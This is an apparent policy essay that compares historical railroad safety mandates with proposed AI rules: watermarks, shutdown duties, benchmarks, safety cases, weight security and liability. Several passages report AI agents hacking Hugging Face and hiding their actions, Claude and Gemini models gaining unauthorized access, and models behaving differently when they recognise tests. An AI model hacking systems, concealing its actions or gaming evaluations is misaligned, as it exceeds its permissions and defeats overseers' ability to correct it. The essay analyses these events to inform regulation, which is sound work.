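How often such viewers would be wrong depends on the share of AI pictures that carry a readable mark. Suppose AI made 400 of every 1,000 pictures on a site. If 38 percent of those carry a mark, 248 AI pictures remain among 848 unmarked ones, and a viewer who trusts every unmarked picture is wrong about 29 percent of them. If 90 percent carry a mark, the error falls to about 6 percent. But viewers may trust unmarked pictures more by then, so each remaining unmarked AI picture could deceive more people. A forger could also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

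Too many labels could also be a problem. Meta signed the European code but warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land.

### One way to read many marks

A program can read metadata only if it knows how the metadata is laid out, so a metadata mark and the format for reading it are nearly the same thing. The European code requires signatories to follow established metadata standards. It does not name C2PA, but C2PA is the leading candidate in practice. When Google signed the code, it said it was working to speed up adoption of C2PA (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

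Watermarks allow more separation. A company could publish its detector so that every platform can run it, but a forger could then test altered copies until the detector stopped finding the mark. The code offers a way around this. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, and they can choose how:

- A standard form of query would let any platform send a picture to a company's detector and understand the answer.
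- A public "signpost" in the content would tell software which company's detector to ask.
- A group of companies could run a shared detector that is open to others.
- Signatories could use another arrangement that works comparably well.

The standard query is the most promising of these. It fixes only the question and the answer, as the shared coupler contour fixed only the surfaces where two cars met, so each company can keep its watermark secret and improve it. The drawback is the number of queries. If every current signatory ran its own detector, a platform with a million uploads a day would have to send 103 million queries a day. A signpost could reduce that to one query per picture, but anyone who can find the signpost can try to remove it, and if they succeed, the platform would have to query every detector. Combining the two would work better than either alone. Companies may also share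 one watermark. Google has partnered with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI on its transparency tools, which include the SynthID watermark.

Once a picture has spread across the internet, nobody can recall it to add a newer watermark, so detectors for old marks have to keep working. The code therefore requires any replacement detector to find earlier marks too. A company that stops offering its detector without a replacement must hand it over to regulators. If platforms used a standard query to check for marks, they would not need to know when a detector had been replaced or handed over.

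The metadata layer is more likely to become locked in. California's platforms do not have to read a format unless it is among the "widely adopted specifications", so a better format would not count until many companies used it, and they would have little reason to use it before platforms could read it. The June version of SB 1000 reduced this problem by also accepting formats that are interoperable with an established one, so the developer of a new format could supply a converter. Europe's code is easier to revise than a statute, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. China's mandatory fields leave less room for a new format, although a file can carry them alongside C2PA's.

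## Required tests and safeguards inside AI models

Content marks help people identify a model's output but do not change how the model behaves. Some proposals would go further by requiring a safeguard in the model or its servers, a specific test before release, or a particular training method. Among safeguards, American legislators have come closest to requiring the ability to shut a model down.

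### Switching off the servers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this power and, before using it, consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

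This was a performance requirement, and a fairly easy one to meet for a company that already starts and stops its models every day. An inspector could order a drill and time it, although the bill did not define "promptly." A complete drill would cut off every customer, so the inspector would probably have to stop one group of servers at a time.

The duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Developers could therefore comply with it, but it excluded downloaded and stolen copies, which officials might most want to stop.

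In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that "adaptability is critical" with such a young technology. He did not mention the shutdown duty, so the veto is weak evidence against a shutdown rule.

SB 1047 was in one respect more adaptable than SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year later. From 2027, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's computation threshold by regulation, whereas only the legislature can change SB 53's. But SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would have risen only with inflation, so models would have fallen outside the law as training became cheaper.

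### A model that accepts being stopped

Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The AI would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Without that rule, training that rewards finished tasks could teach a model to work around the others.

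Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that an attack in July 2026 had made the issue urgent. About 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

When Microsoft asked for public comments on its draft code of conduct in September, it had not yet trained any model on the draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. The code binds only Microsoft, but a legislature could copy its wording.

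A server switch and a cooperative model protect against different failures. The switch works however the model behaves, as long as staff notice a problem in time and the model runs only on machines they can reach. Cooperation matters most before anyone has noticed a problem. Agents that hide their activity delay the decision to stop them, and the switch could not stop a model that had copied its weights to another company's servers. Cooperation does little against thieves, though, because they can retrain a stolen model to ignore its former owner.

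Stopping a server is also easier to inspect than a model's response. It is routine, so an inspector who has seen it work several times can reasonably expect it to work again. A model's response can change with the wording of a request or the task it is doing, so an inspector can only test a sample of situations.

If a model accepts the stop command in all of 300 randomly chosen tests, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a service that stopped its agents a million times a day could have up to 100 failures a day. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test.

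### How long a test stays useful

A law could require every model to reach a minimum score on a particular benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests how quickly such a rule could become outdated. OpenAI released this benchmark in August 2024 to measure programming ability. It contains 500 real faults from open-source software projects. A model must fix each fault in the code, and hidden tests check the result.

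In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 percent, were faulty. If a law had required a score of 90 percent, a model that passed all the other problems would still have had to pass at least 32 of the faulty ones. This would have given developers a reason to train on the answers or the quirks of the tests. The benchmark was useful for about 18 months, so a regulator that spent a year writing it into a rule would have had about six months before it needed replacing.

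A safety law would more likely name a test of dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, which a model passes by scoring low. If the questions leaked into training data, the score could rise and make the model look more dangerous than it was. But a developer could also train the model to refuse those particular questions while still answering similar ones. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk but also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions.

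The way a test counts correct answers can matter as much as the questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. They built the set from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

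The same models would therefore pass or fail a legal minimum of 95 percent depending on the counting method. Even a small weakness can cause a drop this large. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right about 86 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately built the exam from questions that had caused trouble, so the 86 percent is not an estimate for ordinary tasks. Misread images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

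Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Safety rules are usually meant to address the worst performance. A regulator could specify how many tries a model gets, how much the wording varies and who chooses the questions, and replace the questions as needed. These testing requirements would probably last longer than any single benchmark.

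### Requiring a method of training

Legislators could instead require a specific method of alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Schuett and colleagues' hypothetical rule would require training with human feedback. Experiments at Anthropic show why it is difficult to choose a method.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude model and measured misbehavior with a test that put the model in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on it, but not its results in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude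 should act and why.

If a law required a good score on the dilemma test, a developer could comply without cheating as Volkswagen did, by training directly on similar cases. Its staff might sincerely believe the model had improved. In these experiments, separate audits revealed the difference, so a regulator that relied on tests would need some that the developer had not trained for.

The advice training worked on one company's older models, but that is not enough reason to require it, because results like these often do not carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A law requiring the most promising method of May 2026 could have repeated the mistake an early brake law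 might have made in 1887, when railroads' own experts briefly favored electric control.

A required training method would also lack one of the main advantages of the coupler deadline, because a developer can train a safer model whether or not its competitors do. A law might still be necessary if competition discouraged developers from spending money on safety, but developers would not all need to use the same method.

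### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators judge the developer's whole argument for safety instead of specifying tests and methods. In this argument, called a safety case, the developer uses organized reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer examines it, and a regulator or the company's board decides whether to go ahead.

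Regulators already use safety cases for nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and some railways. The method spread after a series of industrial accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s. Critics blamed the older design rules for failing to make companies examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model:

- The **objective** is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million a year.
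- The **argument** is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities.
- The **evidence** includes test results, experts' judgments of which abilities would be dangerous, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.
- The **scope** says who can use the model and with which safeguards. It also allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer has to write a new case.

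No test could directly measure the risk in this objective, because at exactly the permitted limit one such event would occur on average every 10 million years. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the argument about the model's abilities is sound. The authors offer the example only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

They argue that specific rules can become outdated and lock in poor safety practices, and that they give developers no reason to do more than the rules require. The short life of SWE-bench Verified and the mixed results of alignment training support this argument, as does the railroad wheel rule that stayed in force for 13 years after tests had contradicted it. Safety cases let a developer switch to a better method at once, although the developer must still convince the reviewer.

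The same flexibility makes a weak safety case harder to reject. An inspector can point to a missing coupler, but a reviewer who doubts a long technical argument can only offer their own judgment against the company's. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate cases may pass, that outsiders may be unable to check the regulator's work, and that officials who depend on companies for information may favor them. They also say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

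### What an outside review found

A review in October 2026 gives some idea of how well outsiders can judge such an argument. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting against their developer's intentions.

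METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

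The review shows that skilled outsiders can find serious faults in a developer's argument, especially if they can read unpublished material. It doesn't show that a regulator would have rejected the argument, since METR agreed with its conclusion and had no power to block a model. METR's agreement will also become less reassuring as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would eventually be unable to argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, and wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

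The legal effect of a review like METR's would depend on who had the burden of proof. In a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues that it is safe. If the law took that approach, a regulator could reject Anthropic's evidence on alignment for METR's reasons, and would then have to decide whether the model's limited capabilities were reassurance enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before they could suspend a model, and METR's doubts would fall far short of showing one.

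A law can make a flexible argument easier to reject by putting the burden of proof on the developer. It can also require the argument to include certain contents, such as results from tests the developer did not choose. SB 1047 took a small step in this direction. It let developers choose the tests but required a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. But under a strict burden of proof, a regulator might block a useful and harmless model because nobody can yet prove that any advanced model is reliably aligned.

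### Protecting the weights

Security for model weights is a better candidate for firm rules because there are well-tested methods for guarding valuable files, and most do not depend on how the model thinks or behaves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest might stop the most capable governments. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It also warns that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years.

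Legislators have so far used broad terms. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protections appropriate to the risk, including against sophisticated attackers. European law requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the American state laws let each large developer describe its own precautions.

One way to be more exact is to use the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that copying all of them over the network would take a thief a long time.

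| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The model's written answers need much less capacity. One megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text a second, although a busy service would need more. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing data as part of stronger security for a new model, so at least one leading developer considers them practical.

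A law could require that copying a complete set of weights over all network connections take at least 30 days. An inspector could check compliance by trying to send out a dummy file. This would be a performance requirement, so the developer could choose its own equipment and change it freely, though it would have to tighten its transfer limits for a smaller model. The rule would not stop an employee from carrying out the weights on a storage drive or a competitor from training a similar model on the original model's answers. It would also need an exception for developers that publish their weights on purpose.

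### Keeping records of incidents

Developers could also start keeping basic incident records before anyone knows which training methods work best. SB 1047 would have required them to report theft or escape of the weights, unauthorized access and critical failures of safety controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Unlike the current state laws, it would have covered thefts that caused no death or injury. A developer can report such events reliably only if its systems record who opened the weights, what its agents did and when a safeguard failed.

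The attack on Hugging Face supports a firm requirement that developers store these records where their agents cannot change or delete them. An inspector could test this by telling an agent to change its own log. METR's review supports a requirement that outside reviewers should be able to see the records, because the examples missing from Anthropic's public report changed METR's opinion of the monitoring.

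The EU's AI Act already requires a different group of systems, high-risk ones such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically, and companies must keep the records for at least six months. Because the EU postponed its deadlines for these systems, little is known about how well the rule works in practice. Records can't prevent an accident by themselves, and full logs of conversations would contain a lot of private information. A rule for frontier developers could avoid collecting much of that information by covering only access to weights, safeguard failures and the actions of agents.

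## What the railroad and AI cases share and where they differ

A coupler law and a rule about AI agents' logs involve unrelated engineering, but anyone drafting either one needs to know the same four things: whether a working device exists, whether firms must act together, how to measure the harm, and who can correct a mistake later.

| Case | Type of requirement | Working device at the start | Firms had to act together | Measure of harm | Room to amend | Time to comply | Outcome so far |
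|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers, 1893 | Performance, implying an interface | Yes | Yes | Yearly counts of trainmen hurt | Congress only; ICC could extend the deadline | Over 7 years | Nearly universal; far fewer injuries |
| Power brakes, 1893 | Performance, then a minimum share of cars | Yes | Partly | Yearly counts of trainmen hurt | ICC could raise the share | 7 years, then rising shares to 1910 | Nearly universal |
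| Locomotive inspection, 1911 | Process | Yes | No | Boiler accidents | ICC | Months | Fewer defects, at a high cost |
| Train control, 1922 | Performance | On about 150 miles of line | Rarely | Collision deaths | ICC | 2½ years, often extended | Isolated stretches |
| Track inspection, 1971 | Fixed method and frequency | Yes | No | Derailments and defects | FRA, mostly by waiver | No obstacle | Little change for 50 years |
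| Passenger car strength, 1999 | Performance, by a substitute measure | Yes | No | Rare crashes | FRA | Months | Kept out some designs until the FRA offered another test |
| Positive train control, 2008 | Performance and interface, technology-forcing | Parts only | Yes | Six or seven preventable deaths a year | Congress set the deadline; FRA certifies designs | 12 years | Complete, at about 20 times the expected benefit |
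| Electronic brakes, 2015 | Design, with exceptions | In trials | Partly | Models of rare derailments | PHMSA, under pressure from Congress | 5½ to 8 years | PHMSA repealed it before the first deadline |
| European freight couplers | No joint deadline | Yes | Yes | Injuries to workers | Not applicable | No deadline | Still the screw coupling |
| State laws on frontier AI | Process | Voluntary frameworks | No | Few incident reports yet | Mostly legislatures | 3 to 12 months; audits later | In force only in California |
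| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Process, with broad principles | Partly | No | Incident reports | Commission can change the threshold | 1 year, 2 before fines | In force; effect unknown |
| Chip location checks | Close to performance | Yes, on over 100,000 chips | No | Estimates of smuggling | Commerce Department | 1 year after enactment | Not yet law |
| Content marks | Performance and interface | Better for images than for text | Yes | Share of content with a readable mark | Code reviews in the EU; legislature in California | About 2 years | Large developers have signed the EU code |
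| Required tests and safeguards in models | Varies | Some | No | Test scores and incidents | Varies | Varies | Mostly proposals |

### Conditions for a helpful mandate

The railroad mandates that went best required something that already worked in ordinary service. By 1893, Janney's coupler had been in use for nearly twenty years and the quick-action air brake for more than five. Nobody had made the parts of positive train control work together when it was mandated in 2008, yet by the end of 2020 it covered every required mile. The parts were familiar, the act specified which accidents the system had to prevent, and the largest railroads could afford to keep paying while their suppliers caught up. The lack of a working device therefore predicts delay and expense better than it predicts failure, though the same mandate might have ruined an industry of small companies.

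A mandate also does more good if it removes whatever was holding firms back. With couplers, each railroad was waiting for the others, and the delay mostly harmed trainmen. Companies need less prompting when an investment saves money as well as lives. *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, by one of the economists behind the Mercatus study of deregulation, argues that many railroad investments do both, and that costly rules shrink the industry and leave it less money for such investments. Locomotive inspection doesn't fit this view well. A railroad could maintain its boilers without waiting for others and might even profit from doing so, but defects fell sharply only once federal inspectors could catch repairs that shops had put off. Staff rushing to release an AI model could put off safety work in the same way.

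The danger should be large compared with the cost of removing it. Suppose the new couplers prevented 59 deaths a year, the lower of the two estimates for 1908, for twenty years. At the opponents' figure of $25 million, each death prevented cost about $21,000, or less than $1 million in today's money, without counting thousands of injuries. Positive train control cost about $14 billion to install. If it prevents seven deaths a year for twenty years, that is $100 million per death prevented. Railroads completed both mandates, so completing a mandate doesn't show that it was worth the money.

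Inspectors have to be able to check compliance with a safety rule, and what they check has to be closely related to the danger. An inspector can test a coupler directly by pushing two cars together. The 1999 strength rule for passenger cars was also easy to check, but resistance to a steady load is only a proxy for safety in a crash. Training computation is a similar proxy for how dangerous a model is.

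Somebody also has to have the power to correct the rule, and has to use it. The FRA had full power to change its rule on discolored wheels but took thirteen years to grant relief from it. The coupler law needed little correction after 1903 because it did not specify a design.

Leaving an industry alone does not guarantee flexibility either. European railways never faced a joint coupler deadline, and they are locked into an older and more dangerous device than the American one. When products must work together, the alternative to choosing a standard deliberately is often being stuck with an existing one.

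### Sorting the AI requirements

Some of the placements below are judgment calls, and several of the requirements are only proposals.

| Likely effect | Requirement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds safe deployment | Tamper-proof records of access to weights, safeguard failures and agents' actions | Each developer can comply alone with its own software, and an inspector can test the result |
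| Speeds safe deployment | A minimum time for copying a model's weights over the network | A leading developer already limits outgoing data, and the rule leaves the equipment open |
| Speeds safe deployment | A drill for shutting down a developer's own servers | Companies already stop servers routinely |
| Speeds safe deployment | Marks on images, sound and video, with a standard query for detectors | Developers and platforms are waiting for each other, and the query leaves each watermark free to change |
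| Locks in an early design | A computation threshold that only a legislature can change | Training becomes more efficient every year |
| Locks in an early design | A minimum score on a named benchmark | SWE-bench Verified was useful for about 18 months |
| Locks in an early design | A required method of alignment training | Results often fail to carry over, and developers don't need to use the same method |
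| Locks in an early design | Operating licenses built into chips | A flaw in the silicon could last as long as the chip |
| Undecided | Published safety frameworks and audits | They lock in little, but nobody has to judge whether a framework is good enough |
| Undecided | Chip location checks under the June 2026 amendment | The wording is open, but Commerce has yet to define "reliable" |
| Undecided | Safety cases | They allow new methods, but no AI regulator has shown that it can reject a weak one |
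| Undecided | Models that never resist shutdown | Inspectors can test only a sample of situations |

A rule could speed deployment even when no developer has to wait for another. Early aviation is an example. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought airplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Hospitals and banks may similarly hesitate to give AI agents much access until someone other than the seller can check what the agents did.

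Published frameworks have the strongest academic support in the undecided group. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls fixed guardrails unrealistic for AI and favors management-based rules, which are process requirements. But such rules need someone to oversee developers, which the state laws don't provide. The first Illinois audits, due in 2028, will be better evidence for frameworks if they make developers change more than their paperwork. Chip location checks would move into the first group if Commerce set a clear numerical standard for them.

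### Drafting a rule that stays open

Charlie Bullock and a colleague at LawAI, a legal research institute, use the term "radical optionality" for policy that preserves flexibility while the future of AI is uncertain. Legislators can write that flexibility into a statute in several ways, most of which have a railroad precedent.

Performance wording helps only if there is more than one way to reach the result. The Mercatus Center quotes a court that said in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. A rule that nobody may copy a model's weights in less than 30 days can be met in many ways, but there are currently very few ways to meet a rule that pictures must carry "widely adopted" metadata.

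An industry standard with a public fallback lets the people who know the equipment choose the details, but stops them from postponing the choice forever. The drawbar standard of 1893 worked this way. The fallback in the EU's AI Act is weaker because the Commission can choose not to use it, as it did when the standards for high-risk systems were late. A fallback is more convincing if it takes effect automatically.

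Letting an agency change the numbers in a rule worked well for power brakes. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its computation threshold, but not its minimum training cost of $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a projection that the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, well below that minimum. An early draft of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under industry pressure.

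Extensions tied to progress protect firms that are trying to comply and don't reward those that wait. When the ICC first extended the coupler deadline, it asked only for reports in return. Congress set better conditions in 2015 for extra time on positive train control, requiring a railroad to do most of the work before it got the extension.

**Equivalence waivers** let a firm use another method if it proves the result is as good, as the FRA allowed for lighter passenger trains. In comments on AI policy, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends waivers, pilot programs and conditional approvals, and cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a successful precedent. That act postponed most federal rules for the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, who first had to accept the risk in writing. The precedent is weaker for AI agents that can harm people who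 never accepted the risk.

Expiry dates force a legislature or agency to review a rule. The FRA's 2025 waiver on track inspection lasts five years. But an expiry date can undermine a mandate that requires a large investment. If the 1893 Act had lapsed after five years, it would have ended in March 1898, when about a third of freight cars still lacked automatic couplers, and railroads that had stalled would have benefited from waiting. Expiry dates are safer for tests, thresholds and exemptions than for the main duty. They also tend to be postponed. Congress first set the space act's pause to end in 2012 and has since extended it to 2028.

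A rule on model weights could combine most of these. It might require protections that delay copying of the weights by 30 days, let CAISI change the length of the delay, and give developers six months to agree on a test before CAISI had to write one. Developers could use any equally good protection. The test would expire every two years, but the duty to protect the weights would remain.

### Objections to the comparison

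The most obvious difference is speed. Couplers did the same job in 1900 as in 1893, so a deadline of more than seven years did not make the law obsolete. If AI training kept becoming six times more efficient each year, a computation threshold would be too high by a factor of about 280,000 after seven years. A developer can also change a model on its own servers in hours, while a railroad had to bring every car to a shop.

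This is a good reason not to copy the railroads' timetable, and it strengthens the case against design requirements. It also lets AI companies comply with many rules in weeks or months. But chips, downloaded weights and pictures with old watermarks do accumulate into an installed base.

A harder objection is that the effect of AI safety rules may be difficult to measure. Coupling cars killed 310 trainmen in 1893, so a large improvement showed up in the figures within a few years. The gravest AI harms may be rare or have no precedent. If a certain kind of disaster happened once every twenty years on average, a regulator would have to wait about sixty years without one to be 95 percent confident that the risk had fallen at all, and by then both the technology and the rule would have changed greatly.

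*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public first decide what failure rate it will tolerate and that developers then prove they meet it. Experts set such a rate for aviation, at one in a billion. The paper notes that no major jurisdiction has done this for AI, and it describes current AI standards as almost exclusively process-based. AI is also now used in settings that once depended on human instinct, such as emergency response, where there is no accident record from which to derive a tolerable rate.

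Officials can at least count near misses. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that afterward Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, and Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. A regulator could track whether such events become rarer per million hours of agent work. That wouldn't show how often a near miss might turn into a catastrophe, so counting near misses answers only part of the objection.

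Companies may not volunteer these reports. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a federal program for sharing information about cyber threats that many businesses joined but few used. It presents aviation as a better model. Airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to Mitre, a research nonprofit, which removes the names and circulates the reports. CSIS suggests that AI companies may need binding requirements to share what they know about risks.

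The railroad record has no example of equipment that behaves better during an inspection. A capable model may recognize a test, so a regulator could approve one that acts differently in ordinary use. The nearest parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less during emissions tests because engineers had written software to detect them. A model could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, and a regulator could similarly sample records of a model's real work. It could also rely more on controls outside the model, such as limits on network traffic. Neither approach helps much in deciding whether a model is safe before its first release.

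Finally, AI developers don't have to make their products work together, as railroads did with their cars, so the best economic argument for the coupler deadline applies to few AI rules besides those on content marks and perhaps common formats for incident reports. A rule that applies to every developer can still help a company that spends three extra months on testing and would otherwise lose customers to one that doesn't.

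### Boilers, medicines and red flags

Lindsey, then a law student, compares SB 1047 with early laws on steamboats, food and road vehicles, and concludes that successful rules need technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt.

The Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but defined neither term. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who each applied their own standard. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It listed acceptable boiler materials and required pressure tests for boilers and licenses for pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded after a poor boiler repair, killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress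 created a central inspection service with power over crews and passenger numbers as well as machinery.

Lindsey blames the 1838 steamboat law for leaving details until later and sees the same fault in SB 1047. The railroad record suggests a narrower lesson, because the drawbar standard also left a detail until later and worked well. It produced one number for the whole country within three months, whereas the steamboat law let every inspector decide separately. California's law resembles the steamboat law in that each developer writes its own framework. The steamboat laws also show that design requirements can do good. Listing boiler materials was crude but better than having no standard, and Congress updated the specifications in 1871.

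Two laws of 1906 had different weaknesses. The Pure Food and Drug Act required manufacturers to list ingredients truthfully but not to show that a medicine worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it did not even forbid false claims about a medicine's effects. Lindsey compares this weakness with SB 1047's focus on computation instead of ability. The Act may be an even better parallel for the current state laws, under which a developer can publish an accurate description of inadequate precautions. After public trust in their products collapsed, the large meatpackers supported the Meat Inspection Act on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Compliance then burdened smaller competitors more heavily, so support from leading AI companies does not by itself show that a rule serves the public.

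Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is often cited as a rule that came too early. It limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of 12 to 14 tons in mind, but the law also covered the light motor cars that appeared twenty years later. Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Critics say Britain lost its early lead in cars because of the delay, a claim that Lindsey repeats without trying to prove it. The rule made sense for a 14-ton engine on a narrow lane, but it defined the vehicle so broadly that the same restrictions applied to much safer ones.

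*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to identify federal agencies worth studying systematically, using five measures such as expertise and attention to uncertain risks. The Environmental Protection Agency came first. The FRA ranked near the 97th percentile, and its rules on train control scored highest among its relevant regulations, but nobody had yet written a case study of the agency for advanced AI. It ranked only in the 34th percentile on enforcement against powerful companies. Several of the measures count words in the federal rulebook, so they show what an agency writes about better than how well it regulates. The paper stresses that a high rank is a suggestion for research, not an endorsement.

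In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws the opposite lesson from history, arguing that people respond to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting laws can lock in early designs and favor large companies, which have the most to gain from shaping the rules. Dickinson would rely mostly on general principles of negligence, contract and fraud, which judges can apply to any technology.

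General law did little for trainmen, however, because courts usually held that they had assumed the risks of the job. Passengers could sue more successfully, but that did not always prevent accidents. In 1871 one train hit another at Revere, Massachusetts, killing 29 people. The railroad was liable for negligence, yet an investigation found that "the corporation had broken no existing law", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

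### Liability as a supplement or a substitute

Liability avoids many of the drafting problems above, because a court judges a company's conduct after harm has occurred and doesn't have to name a device in advance. A court can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not providing a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Liability should suit AI developers better than it suited railroads choosing couplers, because developers, like the tug's owner, can add most safeguards alone.

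Lawyers disagree about how strict AI developers' liability should be. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, wants strict liability for frontier AI because only the companies have access to the evidence of carelessness. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

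*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) defends the negligence standard but would make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim's case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help people who cannot find an independent expert, since many specialists have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access.

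No version of liability works well for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing ruinous claims may gamble on riskier projects to save itself.

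Insurance does not fully solve this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers could improve safety most in managing catastrophic accidents, but insurance mostly shares the limits of tort law. It works poorly for harms that are slow, widely spread, or without a clear cause. In 1957, Congress capped nuclear operators' liability at the amount insurers could cover, which made payment more certain but left others to bear any larger loss.

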